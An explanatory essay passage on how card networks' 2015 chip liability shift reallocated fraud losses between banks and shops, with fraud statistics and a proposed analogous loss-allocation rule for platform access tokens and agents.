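Private companies have shifted security losses among themselves without waiting for courts. A thief can copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, but a chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy is useless. American shops had little reason to buy chip readers as long as the bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud. From October 2015, the major card networks moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only read stripes, the shop's side of the transaction paid.

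Visa reported that American shop locations accepting chip cards rose from under 400,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million in 2019. At shops that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This figure excludes shops that had not upgraded, and some of the fraud probably moved to them.

Criminals also moved online, where a chip doesn't prevent fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the new rule didn't cause the whole increase. Petrol stations, where replacing the pumps was expensive, got extensions until April 2021.

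A platform such as Salesforce could write a similar rule for access tokens. When a thief used a token that never expired, the app's vendor would bear the loss if it had not offered short-lived tokens, and the customer would bear it if it had declined them. The platform can see which kind of token each connection uses, so it could settle most cases without a long investigation into who was careless.

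The card networks had two advantages that agents lack. Every bank and shop had already agreed to their rules, and each fraudulent purchase had a price. Fraudulent refunds and stolen computing also have a clear price, but a leaked address doesn't, and the person it belongs to has no contract with the platform. Cardholders were already largely protected from fraud losses before 2015, so the networks only had to decide which company would pay. For the stranger in the retailer's database, a court or legislature would first have to decide that someone has to pay.
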